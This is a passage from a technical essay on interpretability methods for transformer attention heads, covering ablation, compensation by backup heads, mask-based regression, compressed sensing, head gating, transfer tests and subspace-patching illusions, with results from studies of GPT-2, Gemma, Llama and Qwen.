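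On either account, an ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the head was idle. We therefore cannot dismiss a regression's five heads just because the model managed without them, but we cannot assume compensation either, since ablating an idle head also has no effect. The same difficulty arises when researchers silence neurons in monkeys. Resolving it requires an experiment in which an idle head and a compensated one would give different results.

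### Ablating heads together

In one such experiment, joint ablation, a researcher ablates head A alone, head B alone, and then both together, and compares the joint damage with the sum of the damage from each. If the heads simply add their contributions, like the ten averaged heads in the earlier toy model, the two figures match. If B takes over when A is missing, ablating either head alone does little damage, and ablating both does much more than the sum. In GPT-2, Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers lowered the average score from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

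Knowing which heads to remove together is difficult. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup head can be identical to an irrelevant head in activity, gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. A regression on recordings from the intact model could not distinguish the two. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each candidate's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once with a known set of heads already removed, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows.

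With the name movers as the known set, this ranking had an AUROC of 0.94 for picking out the eight backups, compared with 0.67 for the best measure taken from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths gave an AUROC of 0.40. So the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. The method looks less powerful elsewhere. Across four kinds of head, its ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each candidate carried out.

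Joint ablations need controls because removing 11 heads might break the model in ways unrelated to the behaviour. One control is to remove random sets of 11 heads. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* uses another in a vision model, replacing each ablation with a change of the same size that is unrelated to what the removed part computed. In that model, compensation for an ablation depended on what the removed part had computed rather than the size of the change.

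Testing every combination of heads is also impossible. The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed has about 67 million subsets. They removed the same sets of heads from the circuit and the full model to see whether the two still behaved alike. The two did behave alike when the sets were random or were whole groups of similar heads. However, a targeted search found sets for which the scores differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score, so the circuit was incomplete even with its backup heads included.

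### Freezing the later components

A researcher can also prevent compensation. They run the model normally and save the output of every later head and MLP, along with the final normalising factor. They then ablate the head and run the same prompt again, restoring the saved values. The later components' outputs therefore stay fixed, so the change in the score comes only from losing the head's direct effect.

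Comparing this frozen ablation with an ordinary one separates the two explanations. If the score falls by 0.5 in the frozen ablation but only 0.2 in the ordinary one, the head was contributing and the rest of the model made up for 0.3 of the loss. If the frozen ablation changes nothing, the head adds nothing directly to the answer, but it may still act through later heads, whose responses the freezing blocked.

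Researchers can also freeze only the components they suspect. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the eight backups at their normal outputs, and the score fell by a further 0.57. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, but with a spread of 0.37, so the comparison with random heads is not decisive. Freezing the eight heads that their method ranked highest lowered it by 0.90.

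The same technique can show whether a head acts through particular later heads. Zhang and colleagues ablated Head 3 in the astronomy model while holding four influential later heads at their normal outputs. For the dustiest galaxies, where Head 3 mattered most, holding those heads fixed reduced the ablation's effect by only 3%, so almost none of Head 3's influence passed through them.

Like ablation, freezing can put the model into a state it never reaches in normal use. When everything downstream is frozen, the result is also just the head's term in the logit sum, which the researcher could have calculated from the original run. This term measures what the head contributed to the answer but doesn't show whether the head computed that contribution.

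## Regressions on recorded activity and regressions on imposed ablations

The misleading regressions in earlier sections all used recorded activity as predictors. The heads' activity varied because the prompts varied, and much else in the model varied with it. Researchers can instead switch off randomly chosen heads in each run and regress the score on which heads stayed on. The regression and its R² are calculated the same way, but the fitted weights now estimate the effects of ablation.

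### Why random assignment removes the shared cause

The new regression is

predicted score = b + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

where xᵢ is 1 if head i is on and 0 if it is ablated. A full list of these ones and zeros is called a mask. In a regression on recordings, an earlier variable u can drive both a head's activity and the score. But a random number generator chooses the mask, and nothing in the prompt or the earlier layers can influence it. On average, u is therefore the same whether a given head is on or off. Researchers often go further and run one prompt many times with different masks, so that differences between prompts play no part at all.

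This example uses the earlier toy models on a prompt where u = 2 and e = 0, with ablation setting a head to its average of 0. In the shared-cause model, the head's weight is 0. In the redundancy model, each of the ten heads has a weight of 0.2, a tenth of the score. In the opposition model, the head's weight is −0.8 because ablating it raises the score. These weights are all correct, whereas regressions on recorded activity gave a slope of about +1 in all three models.

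Random masks also solve the problem of near-copies. Even if two heads' recorded activities rise and fall together, the masks turn the heads on and off almost independently, so the regression can estimate an effect for each.

### Head attribution

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) developed regression on imposed ablations for neural networks in general. For one image classifier with 22,720 components, their predictions for new random ablations had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual results. Adding up the effects of ablating each component alone gave a correlation of only 0.34. They acknowledge that there is no obvious reason why a sum of fixed effects should describe such a nonlinear network, and justify the method by how well it predicts.

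Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, applied the method to attention heads. They asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph, and looked for the heads that carry information from the image to the text. Ablating heads one at a time revealed little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the logit in 80% of cases. For each image, they therefore did the following:

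1. Choose 75% of the model's heads at random.
2. In those heads, replace the keys and values of the image's tokens with averages over 100 images. The heads can still attend to the text, but they no longer receive information about this particular image.
3. Run the model and record the logit of the right answer, on a scale where 0 is the result with every head ablated and 1 the result with none ablated.
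4. Repeat this 10,000 times, with a new random choice each time.
5. Fit the regression to 80% of the runs, using an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties.
6. Compute R² on the remaining 20%.

The average R² ranged from 0.77 to 0.92 across the ten models. It measures how well the regression predicts the effects of new masks on the same image, so it does not directly measure how well the regression predicts effects on other images. Each model gives the same logit whenever the image and mask are the same, so there is no random noise, and the regression's prediction errors must come from interactions between heads or from error in estimating the weights.

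To test the weights, Kim and colleagues ablated every head, then switched heads back on in order of weight, largest first. This order recovered 80% of the logit with fewer heads than ordering them by their attention to the image or by their individual ablation effects. A head's recorded attention to the image did not correlate significantly with its weight. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, reports a similar mismatch for one head whose influence showed up only under ablation and not in any of six measures of attention and output.

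### Finding a few heads with few ablations

Head attribution is expensive. Each image took about 0.8 GPU hours with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, show that far fewer runs can be enough when only a few heads matter. Compressed sensing is a technique for reconstructing a signal that is mostly zeros from a small number of measurements. Here the signal is the list of the heads' ablation effects:

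y = Φx + ε

The vector y holds the model's accuracy in each of M runs. Φ is a table with one row per run and one column per head, in which 1 means that the head is ablated, the reverse of the coding above. The vector x holds the effect of ablating each head, and ε is whatever the sum of these effects misses. Bair and colleagues estimate x with the lasso, choosing x and the baseline accuracy β₀ to minimise

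(1/2M) ‖y − (β₀ + Φx)‖² + λ‖x‖₁

where the last term is the lasso penalty. The heads with the most negative values are the ones whose ablation does the most damage.

The method assumes that only k of the N heads matter much (sparsity) and that the effect of ablating several heads is roughly the sum of their separate effects (additivity). Under these assumptions, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k log(N/k). For 5 heads out of 1,024, this is about 27 times an unspecified constant. Without sparsity, a regression needs at least N runs.

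A model with six heads and a normal score of 10 shows how this works, and how it can fail.

| Run | Heads switched off | Score if only head 5 matters | Score if heads 5 and 6 are backups for each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 5 | 6 | 10 |
| B | 2, 3, 6 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 4, 5, 6 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose that only head 5 matters, and that turning it off lowers the score by 4 points. The score falls in runs A and C, and head 5 is the only head that is off in both. Three runs are enough to identify it, whereas testing each head separately would take six. The same scores would arise if heads 1 and 4 each had a 4-point effect instead. The lasso selects head 5 because it penalises the total size of the effects, which is 4 for head 5 alone and 8 for heads 1 and 4 together. Identifying head 5 from three runs therefore depends on the sparsity assumption.

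Suppose that heads 5 and 6 do the same job, and that the score falls by 4 only when both are off, which happens only in run C. The simplest additive explanation is that turning off head 4 lowers the score by 4, because head 4 is also off only in run C. This explanation fits all three runs with an R² of 1, although head 4 does nothing. A fourth run with heads 1 and 4 off would expose the error, since the predicted score is 6 and the true score is 10.

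### Five heads for mathematics

Bair and colleagues tried the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They measured Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on 100 problems under each of 100 masks. Each mask set about 2% of the model's 1,024 heads to zero, or about 20 heads, so each head was off under only about two masks.

Ablating the five heads with the most negative estimates lowered accuracy on the full test by 41 percentage points on average, from 78.5%. Accuracy on a separate arithmetic test fell by 60 points, while the average score on four general benchmarks fell by 1 point. Ablating five random heads changed GSM8K accuracy by about 6 points on average. In the other five models, ablating the top five heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by between 23 and 61 points.

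| Search method in Llama-3.1-8B | Evaluations of the model | Change in GSM8K accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Test every head, remove the worst loss, then test the rest again | 5,120 | −55.4 |
| Test every head once | 1,024 | −47.9 |
| Compressed sensing, purely random masks | 200 | −39.5 |
| Compressed sensing, each head ablated about equally often | 100 | −48.4 |

The last figure comes from one favourable search; the average over three random seeds was the 41 points above. The count of 100 also leaves out the evaluations needed to choose the settings. Trying the three mask counts and three ablation rates that Bair and colleagues recommend would take 1,800 evaluations if none were reused. The search that used the most evaluations found the most damaging set, possibly because retesting after each removal can find heads that matter only once others have been removed.

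These results are good evidence that a few heads are necessary for the task, but weaker evidence that their effects are additive. When Bair and colleagues ablated the five heads cumulatively in ranked order, the successive losses were 28.1, 2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8 points. If the effects were additive and the ranking correct, each loss would be no larger than the one before it. The losses instead rise from the third head onward, so either the ranking is wrong or the heads interact.

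The ranking is unstable. Of the five heads that ranked highest when every head was tested once, a search with 100 masks found a third on average, and one with 300 masks found about half. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads account for most of the loss, so the others are hard to rank. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), which used the same approach with 200 masks on a model with 1,152 heads, takes the safer view that the additive equation is a ranking heuristic, and does not assume that heads act independently.

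### The ablation rate changes the answer

In the toy model, switching off either of the two backups alone does no damage, but switching off both does 4 points of damage, so their whole effect is what Gong and colleagues call an interaction. Whether a regression detects such a pair depends on how many heads each mask switches off.

Suppose each of the two heads is off with probability p, independently of the other, and the number of runs is very large. In the best additive regression, ablating either head lowers the predicted score by 4p points, and R² is 2p/(1 + p).

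| Share of heads ablated | Estimated cost of ablating each head | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.86 |

In the intact model, ablating either head alone does not lower the score. At an ablation rate of 2%, both heads are off in only one run in 2,500, so a search with 100 masks would almost certainly miss them both. At 75%, the regression gives each head a large weight, because the other is usually already off and ablating it then lowers the score by 4 points. The R² is 0.86, even though the two heads' effects are not additive in the intact model. The regression would predict a score of 12.25 for the intact model, when the true score is 10.

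The R² values that Kim and colleagues report show that the heads' effects roughly add up when three quarters of the heads are already off, but not that they add up when all the heads are working. A useful further check would be to predict the intact model's logit from the fitted weights.

The high ablation rate does help find redundant heads. Kim and colleagues tried rates from 12.5% to 87.5%, and those above 50% gave better rankings. They also had to ablate many more heads to bring the logit below 20% of its normal value than they needed to recover 80% of it, which suggests redundancy. This gap widened in larger models.

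Predictions can also get worse when the ablation rate changes. Shah and colleagues fitted one of their regressions with 10% of components ablated. The average correlation between its predictions and the true results was 0.74 at that rate, 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. The decline is gentle, but these results cover only a small range of rates.

### Adding interactions to the regression

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) extend the regression to include interactions. They fit a model built from decision trees to the results of random masks, then extract the most important effects of single heads and of combinations of heads. They applied the method to groups of three layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using history exam questions. Removing heads chosen with this method preserved more of Llama's accuracy than removing heads chosen with the lasso. Interactions, especially between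 heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers.

Bair and colleagues reply that finding a few dominant heads doesn't require modelling interactions. With 300 evaluations, their method found five heads whose ablation lowered the GSM8K score by 41.1 points, while ProxySPEX with 500 evaluations found five whose ablation lowered it by 41.9. ProxySPEX had an easier search, over only 96 heads, but it had a tenth of the evaluations that Butler and colleagues used.

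Interactions can also make a joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports ablations of induction heads, which continue repeated text, and of the larger communities of heads around them. In four models, the damage from ablating five induction heads and the damage from ablating the rest of the community added up to well over the damage from ablating both groups at once. This would happen if both groups carried out steps of the same process, since losing either step would break it.

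Some apparent interactions come from the choice of score. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) looked at answers that changed when 21 heads of Qwen-VL 7B were ablated together. In 85.5% of these cases, no single ablation changed the answer. But single ablations did shift the logits, so each may have moved the model part of the way towards a different answer. Accuracy, the score that Bair and colleagues used, has the same kind of threshold. Heads could contribute additively to the logits and still have non-additive effects on accuracy.

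### Learning a switch for each head

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the random on–off switches with gates, which are adjustable numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply each head's output. Gradient descent adjusts all the gates together to maximise the probability of the right text, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

A gate that ends up near 1 could belong to a head that helps or to one that makes no difference. To tell the two apart, Nam and colleagues continue the fit twice from the same starting point, nudging the gates slightly towards 1 in one run and towards 0 in the other.

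| Type of head | Gate after a push towards 1 | Gate after a push towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating (helps the task) | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Interfering (harms the task) | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Irrelevant | Near 1 | Near 0 |

The labels were tested in four Llama 3 models by closing gates one after another. Closing the gates of facilitating heads made the right text less probable, closing those of interfering heads made it more probable, and closing those of irrelevant heads changed little. The method can therefore identify heads that make the right text less probable.

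The labels often changed when Nam and colleagues repeated the fit with a different random seed. On a syntax task in Llama-3.1-8B, 68.5% of heads were labelled facilitating in at least one of ten fits, but only 1.4% were in all ten. On mathematics, the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several different sets of heads that are each enough for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. An additive regression cannot represent this dependence because it gives each head one fixed effect. At best, a head's weight is its average effect over the combinations of active heads that the masks produced.

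### What the ablation removed, and what the head was doing

The weights also depend on what the ablation removes. Kim and colleagues removed only the information from the image, so a head essential for understanding the question could still get a weight of 0. Bair and colleagues set a head's whole output to zero. When they instead replaced the outputs of their five mathematics heads with average outputs, the result was similar, with a loss of 36 points on GSM8K compared with 41 for zeroing. But as Shah and colleagues point out, the regression predicts how the model responds to the unusual activations that an ablation creates.

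Ablating a head can lower accuracy on a task even when the head's computation is not specific to that task. When Bair and colleagues ablated a single head in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell by 81 points on mathematics and 38 points on the general benchmarks. On mathematics problems, the model often just repeated one sentence of its reasoning. The head is necessary for much besides mathematics. Bair and colleagues say that a drop in accuracy indicates that a head was responsible for some task-specific computation, but they call heads like this one universal and exclude them from their lists.

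The more specific heads may not do the mathematics either. Head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15 account for most of the lost accuracy on GSM8K. According to earlier work that Bair and colleagues cite, one tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. They probably move the numbers to the position where an MLP adds them, like the operand heads in GPT-J. If they did the addition themselves, ablating them could lower accuracy by just as much, and the regression would look the same.

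Kim and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in the vision-language models. For a photograph of a dog, the outputs of some of the most important heads favoured the word "dog". They suggest that the model may already have partly converted the image into words at the image's own tokens, and that the heads retrieve the result. If so, the heads with the largest weights would be readouts.

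## What it shows when removing the heads does change the behaviour

Suppose that ablating the five heads that predict the Mary–John score makes the model stop ranking Mary first. The output then depends on those heads, which R² could not show. Even if the ablation result is perfectly clean, we would need separate evidence to conclude that the heads compute the answer.

### Six heads that turn a 6 into a 7

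Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave language models prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", where each example answer is one too high. A model that picks up the pattern answers 7 instead of 6. All six models they tried sometimes gave these off-by-one answers, and did so more often with more examples. With 16 examples and single-digit numbers, Gemma-2 9B, an open Google model with 672 heads, gave them 86% of the time.

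The researchers used path patching to find which heads change the model's answer from 6 to 7. "Previous token" heads act at the answers in the examples. At the 3 in 1+1=3, the model has presumably prepared to output 2, and these heads seem to encode the mismatch between 2 and 3. Six "function induction" heads, in layers 25 to 39, act at the final equals sign, where they attend back to those answers and retrieve this information. Four heads in the last two layers then seem to weigh the competing answers.

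Ye and colleagues ablated the six function induction heads by replacing each head's output with its output on the same problem preceded by correct sums. Off-by-one accuracy fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Ablating six random heads had little effect.

The replacement outputs came from runs of ordinary addition, so they might have pushed the model towards 6. But setting the heads to zero, which wouldn't do that, gave the same 0% and 100%. General damage is also an unlikely explanation, because a damaged model would make various errors, whereas Gemma went back to adding correctly. The ablation seems to have removed the extra step and left everything else working.

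### Giving the instruction or carrying it out

These heads do not compute the 6, since the model still gets 3+3=6 without them. At most, they add the one.

Ye and colleagues tested this by adding the heads' outputs to a much simpler prompt, such as "2=2, 3=?", where the expected answer is 3, and measuring how each digit's logit changed. Writing x for the expected answer, head 7 in layer 39 raised x+1, head 1 in layer 32 raised every digit above x, and head 9 in layer 24 lowered x. Together, the six heads and three weaker ones raised x+1. When the examples were off by two instead of one, the effects of several heads changed to match the new offset.

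This is good evidence that the heads carry "+1". They could write either the finished answer or an instruction that later components carry out. A fixed vector that acted directly on the logits would favour the same digit whatever x was. So if the heads send much the same signal each time, something after them has to combine it with x. The researchers suggest that later attention and MLP layers may do this. They found that MLP layers mattered at certain positions but left them for future work.

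To settle this, a researcher could let the six heads act on 3+3, then replace the model's internal 6 with an 8 from another prompt. An answer of 9 would mean that the model adds the 1 after the heads have acted, while 7 would suggest that the heads had already written the result.

Other results also support the idea of an instruction. Ablating the same six heads disrupted other tasks that involve shifting an answer, including a cipher that moves each letter two places along the alphabet. The heads also depend on other components. On ordinary prompts, the logit of 6 was higher than that of 7 by an average of 7.17, and on off-by-one prompts it was lower by 1.26. With components outside the 18-head circuit knocked out, the logit of 6 on off-by-one prompts was still higher by an average of 0.56, so the circuit accounts for 78.4% of the shift. Adding six more heads raised this to 89%, which made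 the logit of 7 higher on average.

### Four kinds of evidence

Quirke separates four findings that researchers often treat as one:

- **Necessity:** removing the head damages performance on the task.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's activity.
- **Repair:** after an ablation, putting the head's original activity back into the same prompt undoes the damage.
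- **Transfer:** moving the head's activity from a prompt that asks for one operation into a prompt that asks for another makes the model switch to the first operation.

He tested them on instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts came from five families of 25 questions each: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits (such as odd or even), dates, and clock times. Factual questions served as a control.

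To find candidates, Quirke zeroed heads one at a time and looked for those whose removal damaged one family more than any other. He found a set of five heads that did this cleanly in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family, counting the factual control. A classifier could identify the family from the five heads' outputs with 76% to 93% accuracy. But random heads from the same layers separated the families as well or better, so decodability barely distinguished the chosen heads.

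### A head that Qwen needs for clock times

The clock-time questions in Qwen show that the four findings do not always occur together. Removing the five chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, making it about six and a half times less probable. The largest drop in any other family was 0.486.

The leading head was head 0 in layer 0. After ablating it, Quirke restored its original output at the question tokens, which repaired 82% of the damage. Restoring it at the answer tokens repaired only 6%. The model therefore needs this head while it processes the question, as it would if the head carried information about whether to add or subtract.

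He then took the head's output from a question about adding hours and put it into a matched question about subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition question's answer rose by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as probable. In a control where both questions asked for the same operation, so there was no change of operation to transfer, the log-probability of the source question's answer rose by 1.338. Distractor answers became more probable too. The first result therefore does not show that the head transferred addition, because its output had carried over something general about the source question.

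Heads in the other models also repaired their own removal but failed to transfer an operation.

| Model and task | Head | Share of damage repaired at the question | Change in log-probability of the source answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | Layer 0, head 0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | Layer 0, head 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | Layer 8, head 11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
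| Llama, comparison | Layer 6, head 4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | Layer 25, head 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | Layer 8, head 1 | 0.95 | +0.126 (similar movement in controls) |

Even the necessity of Qwen's leading arithmetic head was less specific to arithmetic than it first appeared. Ablating the head had a selective effect when Quirke measured log-probabilities. But when he counted wrong answers instead, ablation caused errors in 9.2% of arithmetic answers and up to 10% of answers in other families.

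### What a failed transfer can prove

A transfer can fail because the head holds no portable state, or because the method is too weak to move the state it holds. Quirke ran positive controls to check whether the method could detect a portable state known to exist. One used a function vector, an average activation from prompts that demonstrate a task. Adding the vector raised Qwen's success at a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt did not state the task, but it never changed the answer when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison.

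The second situation is the relevant one here, because every head transfer had to override an explicit request. The only positive control to succeed at this was a two-layer transformer that Quirke trained to add and subtract modulo 10. In one of three trained copies, the choice of operation was compact enough to move. Injecting it raised the share of switched answers from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the most effective control change of the same size. The other two copies did not form such a compact state, so they do not test the method. The successful test also moved a direction in the residual stream rather than the output of a head.

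Quirke also tried longer problems in Qwen, such as (a+b)×c. He found a direction in the residual stream that clearly distinguished plus from minus and added it while the model was answering. The model never gave the answer for the other operation in 32 attempts to switch it from plus to minus or 32 from minus to plus, so the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 10.9% for each. The result was the same for (a+b)+c. On (a+b)×c, though, the added vector had much effect for only one of the two switches, and an attempt to repeat the test in Llama failed before the vector was added.

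The full set of transfer controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and family, and the head transfers lack formal confidence intervals. Quirke therefore declines to conclude that portable operations are absent. MLPs, groups of heads or untested heads might hold them. The results do support the conclusion that a head can pass the tests of necessity, decodability and repair without passing the transfer test.

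### Is transfer too strict a test?

A head's output might be useful only in the context that produced it, even though the head performs a definite computation on each prompt. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the output of GPT-2's suppressing head lowers the score for "love" as the next word. That output would be of little use in a sentence where nothing predicts "love".

A more fundamental problem with Quirke's test is that a head that really does add could easily fail it. The test moves a head's activation, which is the result of its computation, but the procedure for adding is in the head's weights. If a head added 3 and 5, its output would represent 8. Moving that output into "4 × 6 =" might push the model towards 8, but it could not make the model add 4 and 6.

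Passing the transfer test would not prove that the heads compute the behaviour either. A function vector transfers successfully because it specifies which task to do, and the rest of the model then does it. The six heads in Gemma probably work similarly. Adding their outputs to "2=2, 3=?" was a kind of transfer test, and they passed it, at least as measured by logits.

The objection is therefore only partly right. A well-controlled failure to transfer counts against the claim that a head's output carries an instruction to add, provided the method could have detected one. It has little bearing on whether the head itself adds. Testing that requires examining the head's input, as in the test proposed earlier for GPT-J's mixed heads.

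### Ablation outside the normal range

All of these tests rely on the altered model still working in roughly its usual way. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that a model's activations are seldom zero. If accuracy falls after a zero ablation, the component may have been important, or the unfamiliar zeros may have disrupted later layers. Mean ablation is less disruptive but can have the same problem.

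Even replacing activity with normal values can produce an abnormal state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a geometric example. Suppose the activities of two units always lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but patching the first unit's value from the first state into the second gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Similarly, patching one head can combine its new value with values in other heads that never occur alongside it.

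Grant and colleagues found such departures in several common methods, including some that control behaviour accurately. They call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later computation and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that the model doesn't normally use. Which description applies can depend on the claim, because a change that has no effect on the final output may still matter for a claim about an intermediate layer.

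For the Gemma heads, there is fairly strong evidence that removing them did not simply disrupt the model, because different ablation methods agreed, removing random heads had little effect, and the model switched to another correct procedure. A fall in accuracy alone would be much harder to interpret.

### Opening a route that the model was not using

Ablation replaces a head's whole output, but showing that a head copies a sum requires changing only the part of its input that represents the sum. Researchers often look for that part by training a direction within the activation so that patching along it has the desired effect, as in distributed alignment search (DAS). *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how DAS can mislead.

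Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only h₃ carries the signal, because the output ignores h₁ and h₂ is zero for every input. With an input of 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second run into the first along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5, but leaves h₁ − h₂ and h₃ at 1. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2×2 + 1 = 5.

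The patch has exactly the same effect as changing the signal from 1 to 5, but it leaves h₃ unchanged. Instead, it uses the variation in h₁, which has no effect of its own, to activate h₂, which does have an effect but is normally constant.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 on the Mary–John prompts. They used DAS to look for a direction that represents which name came first, once in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and once in the residual stream just after that layer. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. Above 100%, the model preferred the wrong name on average.

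| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the MLP, most of the effect came from combining the direction with a part that the MLP's output weights ignore. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. An effective direction could still be found after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, so the effect does not depend on anything the MLP has learned.

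### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the same check would reject a correct explanation. When they removed the part of h₃'s direction that the output weights map to zero in the small network, patching from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5. This is only 20% of the effect, even though h₃ is the unit that carries the signal.

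By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, so it would score higher on the check than h₃. If the researcher rescales what remains of each direction to unit length, as Makelov and colleagues did in their code, both directions keep 100%. Either way, the check can't identify the right direction, because the network has a single output and every direction with any effect becomes the same one once the ignored part is removed. GPT-2's MLP outputs 768 numbers, so different directions can remain distinct after the ignored part is removed.

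Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2, because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts. A large relative fall in the logit difference can be trivial in practice. If the right name's probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference would halve but the answer would stay the same. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, because it trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts.

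Wu and colleagues prefer to call these effects facts about the geometry of the network. Makelov and colleagues accept that in the small network, choosing different coordinates would make the "illusory" direction look like the real one. The two groups disagree less about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and changed the model's answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream but only 4% in the MLP, and concluded that the MLP holds hardly any information about name position. They also found that no single head in layer 8 was enough to change the answer and that the information was spread across many of that layer's heads.

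Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways are inactive on all the test prompts but can switch on during an intervention. The researchers can also turn them off, which shows which successful interventions relied on them. When they trained DAS on the altered models, for three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes on a pronoun task relied mainly on the planted pathways. Two common measures of distance from normal activity were worse than chance at picking out the misleading successes on this task.

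Liu and Chen then looked for such successes in unmodified models. They limited each later neuron to the range of values it takes in normal runs with the same answer, and checked whether the patch still worked. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on activity outside that range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, but only when they kept DAS from using the directions most likely to hold the real signal. The test is unreliable for pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range. So a search will readily use a hidden route if one exists, but there is little evidence so far that this is common in unmodified models.

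This failure affects the more precise tests needed to show what a head computes. It doesn't affect the ablation of whole heads, which replaces a head's entire output without separating one part from another. For the more precise tests, Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream and checking more than the change in output.

### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu describe the general problem as the difference between validation and identification. A validation score, such as the fall in accuracy after an ablation, measures what changed. Identification requires reasons why that change supports one mechanism over the alternatives. If removing five heads destroys the Mary–John behaviour, the score is the same whether the heads work out the answer, bring in the names, copy a finished answer or supply something that every task needs.

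In the audit of ten hand-picked papers mentioned earlier, Lin and Liu judged that five used a validation score as causal evidence without separately stating the assumptions behind it, and that three did so in part. The two that did state the assumptions separately were both critiques of existing methods. One person classified all ten papers.

A follow-up with 30 papers and two coders is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The coders saw only abstracts and publication details. They recorded no paper with a section on identification assumptions, but an abstract would rarely reveal whether a paper has one. Either 19 or 26 of the papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders agreed on only 57% of papers when judging how fully the authors had disclosed their assumptions.

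Any causal conclusion from an ablation needs assumptions, whether or not other papers state them, so the argument doesn't depend on those counts. Lin and Liu ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions were wrong. They acknowledge that such sections could become a formality, and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that evidence could count against.

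In the Gemma study, the claim that six heads add the one would rest on the assumption that no later component does the addition. Replacing 6 with 8 would test that assumption. If the model answered 9, researchers could still say that the heads signal Gemma to add one, but they would have to look for the addition in later layers.

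## What neuroscience learned from encoding models that predict well

Neuroscientists also infer mechanisms from models that predict well, and several groups have checked how reliable these inferences are. Some of these models, called encoding models, predict brain activity from a stimulus or from an artificial network's response to the same stimulus. Others, called decoding models, use brain activity to predict the stimulus or what the person does.

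A regression of the Mary–John score on five heads is a decoding model because it predicts behaviour from internal activity. The helix formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J's heads is closer to an encoding model because it predicts the heads' activity from the numbers in the prompt.

The comparison is looser for encoding models built from artificial networks. When GPT-2's activations predict a reader's brain activity, the claim is that GPT-2 and the brain process the same text in similar ways, not that GPT-2 acts on the brain. An attention head, by contrast, may affect the output it predicts. Still, in both cases researchers infer a mechanism from a good fit when other mechanisms might fit just as well.

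### Which causal claims each kind of model supports

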